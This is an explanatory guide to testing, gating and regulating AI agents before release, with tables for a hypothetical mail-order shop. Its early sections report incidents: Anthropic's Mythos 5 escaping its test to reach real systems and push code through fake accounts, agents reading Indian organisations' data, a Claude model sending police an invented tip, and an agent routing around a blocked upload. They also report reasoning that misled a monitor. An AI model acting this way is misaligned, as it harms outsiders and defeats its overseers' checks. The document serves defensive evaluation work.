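Anthropic left some exercises that teach a model to respect limits out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made models lazy. The company now calls this a mistake and a possible reason for the model's record. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models do better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested.

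The July explanation suited Anthropic because it shifted attention from the model to the set-up, which makes the company's later retreat from it more credible. Most plausibly, the open connections made harm possible, and the models' dispositions largely determined how often it happened and how far it went. A tester can do much more about the connections than about the dispositions. Closing the connections protects outsiders even if the model is reckless, whereas even the best models in Anthropic's simulation sometimes did serious harm.

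### Exposed credentials at the organisations reached

An agent that escapes a test environment still needs a way into other systems. In October 2026, India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI developers had reported agents reaching the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. CERT-In's *Advisories* describes agents reading business records, including personal and confidential data. The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configuration and public code, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions.

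These incidents therefore required errors on both sides. The agents exceeded their assigned tasks, and the organisations had left access open to anyone who looked. None of the organisations noticed, and in some cases agents found and used the same exposed credential again in separate operations.

CERT-In did not name the developers or the organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), it also did not say whether the agents had changed anything, and press reports do not give the number of organisations affected. It is unclear whether the testers opened the internet connections deliberately, as AISI did, or by mistake.

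Weak security in the affected systems contributed to other cases too. Anthropic's models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login, and the two organisations the company had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Bot Mutiny also lists a test in May in which Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites by guessing. A tester can't fix other organisations' systems and has to assume that some are insecure.

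### What to do before and during a test

After its incidents, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the practices it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Those practices and AISI's lessons suggest the following order of work.

1. Agree on duties with any vendor. If another company supplies part of the environment, the two should write down who closes the network, who checks it, who watches the runs, who can stop them and who informs anyone affected. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection by checking for it.

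2. Probe the network exits from inside. A script on the test machine should try to contact an outside server that the tester owns, using every means available to the agent, such as web requests, email and software installation. The tester then checks that server's log for anything that arrived. The probe has to cover every machine the agent might reach and every credential in the exercise. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during its task, so a probe from its starting point alone might have found nothing. Anthropic wants this check before every evaluation, with the connection to the model itself as the only permitted exit. To look for unknown flaws, it also recommends that the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access, and stop and report if it succeeds.

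3. Match the prompt to the facts. The tester compares each claim in the prompt with the results of the probe. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" in place of claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still makes sense if someone has left a connection open, whereas the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

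4. State the scope. The prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and parts of the network. AISI's prompts identified which networks were in scope, but Chaos Labs notes that they didn't explain how agents could use the public internet or forbid them to deceive people. Stating the scope is not enough by itself. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder of the scope into Mythos 5's transcript just before a harmful step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. With three of the model's own turns in between, it stopped only 40 percent of the time.

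5. Avoid the names of real companies. The tester should search for every invented company, web address, email address and software package, and register any web address that the test uses so that nobody else can. Addresses ending in ".example" are permanently reserved and therefore safe, but they may reveal to the model that it is in a test.

6. Confirm that the task is solvable. A person or a script should complete it by the intended route, in the same environment and under the same rules as the agent. This would have exposed AISI's faulty prompts, as long as the person obeyed the stated scope. Broken tasks are common enough to justify the effort. During a month-long review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for problems that included broken tasks and misconfigurations.

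7. Watch the runs live. A monitoring program that knows the scope should end a run and alert a person as soon as the agent leaves it. The monitor should not rely on the agent's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

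Some tests need something from the internet, as AISI's did. The tester can often download the tools beforehand and copy them into the environment. If the agent has to make live requests, the tester can restrict them to a list of allowed addresses. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A closed network makes some tests less realistic, but testers can check most agents for tool misuse without giving them access to the whole internet.

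Much of this is quick for the shop. Its tester would replace every customer's email address with one the shop owns, connect the agent to the payment service's test system, and run the probe to confirm that the email tool can't reach anyone else. The tester would also check that the invented orders exist, since an agent that can't find an order may look for it in places it was never meant to search.

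Live monitoring matters even when nobody expects the agent to attack anything. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had used a public form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Testers should keep the network logs and transcripts from every run and search them all afterwards, including those from environments they believe were sealed.

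## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

After testing, someone has to decide for each finding whether to block the release, have the builder fix the fault first, release the agent with narrower access, or accept the risk. Whoever accepts a risk should sign their own name and record the reason and a date for reconsidering it. If "the team" signs instead, no one person is responsible for reconsidering the risk when the agent gains more users.

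### Ranking the findings

The most useful criteria are who can reach the fault, what it exposes and whether anyone can undo the harm. For the mail-order shop's agent, the decisions might look like this:

| Finding | Who can reach it | What it exposes | Can the shop undo the harm? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction makes the agent email out other customers' records | Anyone who can email the shop | Names, addresses, payments | No | Block until the builder has redesigned the agent |
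| The agent's key can delete payments | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Payment history | Only from a backup | Fix by issuing a read-only key, then test again |
| The agent sometimes refunds undamaged goods | Customers | Up to £50 per conversation | Rarely | Release it to draft refunds, which staff then pay |
| Fifty warehouse workers can open the agent, but only ten need it | Employees | Parcel status without names | No, but the harm is slight | Accept for three months, signed by the warehouse manager |

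Lasting harm is common enough to record in its own column. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among cases where the reports showed whether the victim could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report bad losses, so these shares are probably too high for agents in general. Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, so a reviewer who checks only what an agent can delete will miss much of the danger.

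Many reviewers give each finding a severity score and add up the scores, but the total understates the risk when faults combine. Suppose one agent scores 12, with six unrelated findings worth 2 points each, such as incomplete logs. Another scores 9, with three findings worth 3 points each. It reads emails from strangers, can open every customer record and can send emails to any address. The second agent is more dangerous because its three faults together let a stranger steal the whole customer list.

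The total score is also a poor guide to which repairs to make. Restricting the second agent's email tool would stop the theft by email but lower the agent's score only from 9 to 6. The reviewer can instead write out each route from a person to a harm, rate the harm, and look for the easiest step to remove.

### The release gate

A release gate prevents anyone from publishing an agent until it has passed stated checks. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) proposes gates for model updates, with written rules for the model's behaviour and separate tests for each kind of risk. In trials on several model versions, these targeted tests revealed declines that overall scores had missed. An agent could meet a single pass mark of 95 percent even if all its failures were wrongful refunds.

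The shop could therefore require the payment service to refuse every forbidden request, the agent to complete 95 percent of ordinary tasks, and 300 adversarial runs to produce no wrongful refund. Even with no wrongful refunds in 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. The shop should set these numbers before testing, when nobody yet has a reason to lower them.

A builder can dismiss a warning but not a gate. Microsoft recommends pipelines with gated promotion, in which an agent moves from development to live use only after approval. Waiting for approval tempts builders to publish some other way, so the builder's account should not have permission to publish.

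The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most release gates. A shop that followed this advice might release the parcel look-up and leave refunds to staff.

### Limiting the damage from errors that testing missed

Each agent should have its own account and keys. If two agents share an account, the payment log can't show which of them issued a refund, and the shop can't shut one out without stopping the other. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and having services refuse any agent not on it. Someone has to create, review and remove these accounts. Separate accounts fail as a safeguard if one inherits broad rights from a group, and they don't stop an agent from misusing its own rights.

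Short-lived credentials expire when the job ends, so they are of little use to someone who finds one a week later. The company needs a service to issue them, and an outage in that service can stop every agent. Expiry also doesn't prevent fast mistakes. The agent that deleted lifeof_jer's database took nine seconds, so a key valid for fifteen minutes would have allowed the same damage.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a design in which the model only proposes an action, and the host software checks it against a permission policy before any tool runs. Checking every call avoids relying on an old decision, but it adds a delay each time, and somebody has to maintain the policy. Jin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety. A check may also miss some routes to the same data. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, limits on an agent's file tools did not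 apply to the commands it could run, so an agent that could not open a file with one tool could print it with another. The service that holds the data is a better place for the check, because every route ends there.

**Limits on outbound channels.** A list of permitted recipients blocks some legitimate messages, and somebody has to keep it up to date. It also fails to prevent leaks when outsiders can access a permitted destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated reviewer stopped it, but a list that allowed the whole site because developers also keep private projects there would have let the report through.

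A sandbox isolates an agent so that it can reach only chosen files and addresses, though the agent can still damage whatever is inside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked ordinary work such as building and testing software, and that repeated offers to run a command outside the sandbox led users to turn the sandbox off.

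YoloFS holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until a person accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the harm. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. Staging works for files on one computer, but it can't undo a sent email or an issued refund.

The shop could release the agent in stages, beginning with ten employees and read-only access, then adding a few customers, and allowing refunds last. This delays the benefits, and somebody has to read the logs before each step. It also works poorly if the first users are unlike later ones. Employees, for example, are unlikely to attack their own shop. The early stages may also miss rare faults, since one that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in the first 500. If such a fault appears after refunds are allowed, returning to an earlier version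 restores the settings but doesn't recover money already refunded.

### Human approval

Approval by a person is the most familiar safeguard, and it is easy to underestimate how long it takes. If the shop's agent takes 400 actions a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only 20 of the actions are irreversible, checking just those takes 10 minutes.

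People asked to check everything tend to save time by checking less carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Those asked to decide on every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed the shop's 400 approvals would take 53 minutes, but these participants let through 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task.

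Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that the number of requests matters, which is a concern at 400 requests a day.

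Developers who review code carefully may not be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent, against 43 percent of those who did not). The survey relies on volunteers' own accounts and can't show the cause, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings about incidents will be enough.

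Better approval requests might help more. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request often shows a command without its effects, so a person who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever that file contains. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and concluded that requests should show whether an action can be reversed. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. The shop's request could read "Pay £48 to this customer for order 1182. You cannot reverse this."

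Checking only 20 actions works only if they are the right ones. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the system's designers or operators to choose them, never the agent. For coding agents, the defaults recommended in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) are a starting point. They block permanent deletion and the reading of credentials, and require approval before an agent deploys software or sends data to an outside host. Blocking an action outright also means nobody has to spend time considering the request.

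Letting users set an agent's permissions worked badly in Yan's experiment. One group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40 percent of excessive actions, compared with 60 percent for people who reviewed each action individually.

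Sorting actions automatically also produces errors. When Yan used a language model to label tools by their consequences, simulated bans failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have covered. At that rate, about three of the shop's 20 daily irreversible actions would go ahead without approval.

A second model can review the other 380 actions. In the same test, Anthropic's automated reviewer, which the company sells, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. That was far more than the testers blocked, but it still missed about one in nine. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

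### Permission settings that mislead

An approval rule is useful only if the software enforces it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, offered no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder, and the access was still in place when a user reopened an old session. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

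Written rules can give false confidence too. Yan (2026, *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*) collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules in them matched a built-in control. The software can enforce a ban on one named command, but a rule such as "never put customer secrets in logs" depends on the model's judgement. Even a built-in control may need a second setting. A list of allowed domains blocks nothing in Claude Code's sandbox unless the developer also turns on strict enforcement.

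Rules from different sources can also conflict. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists cases such as an old "always allow" decision that overrides a newer ban. To find such stored decisions, testers should withdraw a permission, then try the action in both a new session and one started before the change.

### What should trigger a new evaluation

Approval applies to the version that the testers ran and the people they expected to use it. At least five kinds of change should reopen the decision:

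| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent follows planted instructions more often or fails ordinary tasks | Every test that uses the model |
| Changed tool description | The model uses the tool differently, or the new text contains a hostile instruction | A reading of the text and the tests for that tool |
| Added connector | The agent gains private data, strangers' text or an outbound channel | The list of leak paths and tests of the new ones |
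| Wider audience | New users have fewer rights than the agent | Tests from the account with the fewest rights |
| Departed owner | Nobody receives warnings, and the agent may still use that person's credentials | A review of ownership, credentials and accepted risks |

Some of these changes happen without notice. Chishti points out that providers update hosted models without changing the version name, so the shop should also run a few tests on a schedule. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

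Estimates of how often tools change depend on what researchers count. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6 percent of the tools it first recorded had later been modified or deprecated. A study cited in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6 percent rewrote their descriptions in the public registry. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so that figure doesn't cover changes to them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how often builders need to rescan live tools. Until someone does, comparing the definitions each time the agent connects is safer than choosing an interval.

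A tool's answers can change even when its version number does not. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools over 77 days. One tool's answers drifted steadily from the originals and reached the maximum difference score on day 55, all under the same version number. Another apparent change came from the researchers' own machine, so a person still has to find out why an answer differs.

### Keeping repeated tests affordable

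Most builders could not afford a full evaluation after every change, but versioned configuration reduces the work. The builder stores the prompt, model name, tool definitions, permissions and filters together, and numbers each combination. The builder can then compare a new version with the approved baseline to see which tests to repeat. If the shop has 60 tests and runs each 20 times, a full evaluation takes 1,200 runs. If only the courier tool has changed and 6 tests use it, 120 runs may be enough. A new model would require all 1,200. The shop can also return to the approved version if the new one fails.

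Past incidents are a good source of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that covers core tasks and earlier failures and runs automatically when the model, prompt, search method or main documents change. The tests check for broken limits, such as a new leak, and don't require identical wording. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes running such tests after any change to a component, including a new tool.

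*Chronicle* (2026) explains that running an agent again rarely reproduces a failure, because the model's output varies and the data behind the tools has changed. It proposes recording the failed run, then replaying it with one component changed and the rest held fixed. For the leaked payslip, the shop could replay the worker's question and the retrieved documents with a new filter and check whether the filter catches the salary. A recording can't show whether the live document store would now refuse the request, so the shop also needs one test with a real low-privilege account. The collection of past incidents will also become outdated as attackers move on to new methods.

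### Agents that no trigger reaches

Unused and ownerless agents can miss these checks. Nobody edits an abandoned agent, so no new version reaches the release gate, and warnings about it may go to an account that nobody reads. Its model and tools can still change, and people can still use it.

An expiry date solves much of the problem. The shop could approve each agent for six months, after which its credentials stop working unless a named owner renews them. An agent without an owner would lose its access even if everyone had forgotten it. But a useful, seldom-used agent, such as one for Christmas returns, may stop working just when staff need it. Microsoft's platform lets administrators quarantine an agent during a review, which is easier to reverse than deleting it. The expiry has to apply to the credentials at each outside service as well as to the agent's entry in the inventory, because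 an old key may keep working after the agent is gone.

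## Dividing responsibility between platform, builder and customer

Three parties can usually prevent a misconfiguration. The platform company chooses an agent's default settings and decides who can change them. The builder chooses the settings of one agent. The customer (the organisation that pays for the platform) can set rules for every agent its employees build. People disagree about who is to blame when an agent ends up with too much access, and the law only partly settles the question.

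### The dispute over defaults

One view is that whoever chooses a setting is responsible for it. Amazon took roughly this view of the Kiro outage when it blamed user error. The best argument for this view is that only the builder knows what an agent is for, and therefore how much access it needs.

The opposing position is that platforms should make unsafe settings hard to reach. Many builders are office staff with no security training and may not notice a risky setting while testing alone. A default also affects far more agents than any single builder does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each build an agent with a tool that uses maker credentials by default, and 90 percent keep that setting. Then 900 agents would run with their builders' rights. If the default were the user's credentials and 5 percent of builders switched to their own, 50 agents would run with their builders'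 rights.

In its February 2026 list of common misconfigurations, Microsoft says that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials by default. But the same passage also says that builders end up with maker credentials partly because this is "the default setting of certain tools". These statements can both be true if most tools default to the user's credentials and a few don't, but Microsoft doesn't name the exceptions.

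Microsoft's account of logins is similarly mixed. It recommends that builders require a login by default, yet one reason it gives for agents lacking a login is that the setting was "left in its default state". It also lists MCP tools that are active by default as a risk.

A builder who switches a tool to maker credentials sees a warning, but one who adds a tool that uses them by default hasn't chosen them and may see no warning until the security scan at publication. A reviewer should therefore check each tool's settings rather than rely on the platform's general default.

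Most of Microsoft's remedies require work from the customer's administrators. For some risks, Microsoft recommends Defender, its own security product, whose research team wrote the post. Microsoft could do more itself, for example by making every tool use the user's credentials by default and letting only an administrator approve exceptions. That would slow down legitimate work, since an agent that runs overnight has no user whose credentials it could use and would need an exception. Some builders would probably switch to a product that nobody in the company reviews.

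The case for making the platform responsible for a setting is strongest when one value is safer for nearly every agent. Few agents should have their builder's full rights or a password in their definition, so a platform can make both difficult to set up without knowing the agent's purpose. The platform can't judge whether a particular agent needs a payment tool, so the builder has to decide that, and the customer has to make sure someone checks the decision.

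### Older research on who causes configuration errors

Researchers argued about the same question long before AI agents existed. In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (2013), Tianyin Xu and colleagues argued that software developers too readily treated configuration errors as the user's fault. They wrote a program that read the source code of seven server systems, worked out which values each setting could take, and tried wrong ones. It found 743 cases in which the software reacted badly, for instance by crashing or failing without an explanation. Developers confirmed or fixed 364 of them.

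*Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu et al., 2015) later found that some systems had too many settings. Up to 54 percent of the settings in the software it studied were rarely changed by users, but each one still takes up space in the manual and gives someone a chance to make a mistake.

This history supports the case against blaming users, but only part of it applies to agents. The 2013 study examined values the software couldn't handle. An agent can run without a login, and the problem is who can then use it. A 2017 study by Xu and colleagues, *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, is closer to the situation with agents. Administrators whose software refused a request often tried one change after another until the request went through, and many of those changes granted too much access. The researchers attributed this partly to error messages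 that didn't explain the refusal.

A builder whose agent can't open a document could easily get rid of the error by switching to maker credentials. If the platform named the missing permission, the builder could request only that one. None of these studies measured how often designers and users were each at fault.

### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the fullest official advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published it on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is advisory and creates no legal duties. It divides the risks into five categories:

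| Category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more rights than it needs, or someone steals its identity |
| Design and configuration | Outside components bring excess rights, the system checks permissions only at start-up, lists of permitted actions are out of date, or agents are poorly separated |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker |
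| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused an outcome |

Misconfigurations, in the sense of excess access, appear in several of the agencies' categories. They list them under privilege as a cause of excess rights, and their example for design and configuration is the support-ticket agent with stale permissions. In their structural example, a small flaw in how agents hand over work makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results that others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. In the accountability example, several agents handle a wrong payment in turn, and the records are so scattered that nobody can find the faulty step.

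For design, the agencies recommend separating agents by function and strictly limiting what they can pass to each other. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Control points should let people watch a task, interrupt it and reverse it afterwards. For configuration, the agencies want settings that fail safely, so that an uncertain agent stops and asks a person. They also recommend approved lists of tools and tool versions, a separate check of each request, and a staged release.

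The agencies advise testers to build scenarios from a threat model, including unusual cases, and to run them at several levels of autonomy. They say testers should vary the model, the tools, the agent's access to resources such as web search, the timing of the test and whether other agents are present. Testers should also collect several responses to the same prompt. The agencies want testers to run these tests throughout development, and also to try to get the agent past its own monitors, filters and approval steps.

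The agencies acknowledge that such tests can guarantee little. Existing methods may give different results after small changes in wording, vary between scenarios, and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies say these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", and they describe the relevant standards as immature. Until standards and tests improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

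This explains the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They even suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be dropped or done another way. But they open the guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they later give detailed advice about high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect many organisations to exceed this limit. They also don't define "low-risk" precisely enough for a reviewer to apply it without further judgement.

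The guidance's design advice is mainly for developers, its development advice is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. These roles don't fit low-code products well. A shop manager who builds an agent by filling in forms is both its developer and its operator, but can't give it a cryptographic identity or design its approval system unless the platform offers those features. Much of the advice to developers therefore describes features that platforms need to supply. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies, and leave them to decide how to divide it between the parties.

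### NIST's overlays for agents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that covers matters such as access rights and logging. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting and adjusting the relevant controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to write overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 to comply with an executive order that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

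The two overlays for agents are still proposals. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. Its project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft for agents. A builder can use the existing catalogue now, but has to work out how each control applies to prompts, tools and borrowed credentials. NIST describes the overlays as guidelines, so the finished versions will not by themselves bind a private company.

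### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law that assigns different duties to providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name. Deployers use one in their work. Most of the Act's security duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

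A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system when it substantially modifies one, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the mail-order shop operates in the EU and its manager turns a general office agent into one that ranks job applicants, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though another company made nearly all of the software.

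The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, requires the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing where relevant. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A platform can therefore avoid them with a sentence in its terms, and the shop would have to meet its own obligations without that help.

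Suppliers of tools and components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access they will give its provider. This doesn't apply to tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the shop's agent used an MCP server with such a licence, the shop would have to examine the server itself.

The main high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay is the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one high-risk standard, on quality management, had appeared.

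Most systems already in use when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The amended article doesn't specify whether a new tool or broader permissions would count as such a change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

Even for ordinary agents, every provider and deployer must now take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explain that the earlier, stricter duty burdened smaller companies in particular. A short course on credentials and sharing for employees who build agents would be a sensible way to comply. But the AI Act doesn't specify whose credentials an agent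 should use or who should be able to open it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating defaults. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software. Under the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The act also requires a secure default configuration, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. These duties start on 11 December 2027.

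Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies depends on where the software runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, explains that for the act to apply, the manufacturer has to supply the product so that users can operate it on their side. Software that runs remotely usually falls outside the act, unless it is a remote part that a covered product needs to work. The guidance isn't legally binding.

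On that reading, the law with the clearest duty to provide safe defaults probably covers a coding agent that developers install on their own computers, but probably not a low-code platform that people open in a browser. It would then exclude many of the products office staff use to build agents.

Where the act applies, it limits which risks a manufacturer can accept. The manufacturer must judge each risk against the required level of security, and can't dismiss it because a fix would be expensive or because the company tolerates such risks. If no available measure is enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose. It must also test regularly and revise its tests when new threats appear, so repeating the same prompts every month would not be enough.

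Responsibility can also move between companies here. Under the act, anyone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, and so does a company that combines components into a new product for sale. A developer who gives away an open-source component without commercial activity has not placed it on the market, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product must do due diligence on it. A company that sells an installable agent containing a free MCP server would therefore have to examine that server.

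The reporting duties are already in force. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that they began on 11 September 2026. They cover vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the timetable:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
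| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware, which the Commission defines as when an initial assessment gives reasonable certainty. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out that the official reporting website doesn't record this moment, so manufacturers need their own evidence of it.

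How these duties apply to misconfigurations is less clear. If criminals exploited an unsafe default in an installed agent, the manufacturer would probably have to report it as a weakness in the product. If one customer had switched off a login that was on by default, the manufacturer could argue that its product worked as intended. Whether anyone has to report may therefore depend on how the dispute over defaults is resolved.

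### Agents that a company builds for itself

Many agents never leave the company that built them. The payslip agent at the mail-order shop is one example, because the manager built it for the shop's own staff and the shop doesn't sell it. If the shop is in the EU, the four texts apply to it as follows:

| Text | Legal force | Effect on the payslip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Relevant, but the shop is free to ignore it |
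| NIST overlays for agents | Guidelines, with no draft yet | None so far |
| AI Act | Binding, with the main high-risk duties still to come | Staff literacy only, unless the agent's use is high-risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with most duties from December 2027 | Probably none |

The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, so building an agent in-house does not exempt the company. Answering questions about holidays and shifts is not in itself a high-risk use, but if the manager extended the agent to decide who gets promoted, the shop could take on a provider's duties even if it never sold the agent.

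The Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarises it, doesn't discuss in-house agents, so the last row is an inference from the rule that a manufacturer has to supply a product to a user. Putting an agent on the shop's website for shoppers probably wouldn't change the answer, because the agent would still run on the shop's side. The mail-order shop would become a manufacturer if it sold the software for other shops to install.

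When the shop's agent shows one worker another's payslip, the shop still has duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to secure the personal data they hold. The AI Act does not change that obligation. The shop can't avoid it by showing that the platform chose maker credentials by default, although it may have a claim against the platform under their contract. If the agent revealed suppliers' prices instead, with no personal data involved, the GDPR would not apply, and the shop would depend much more on its contracts and its own release checks.
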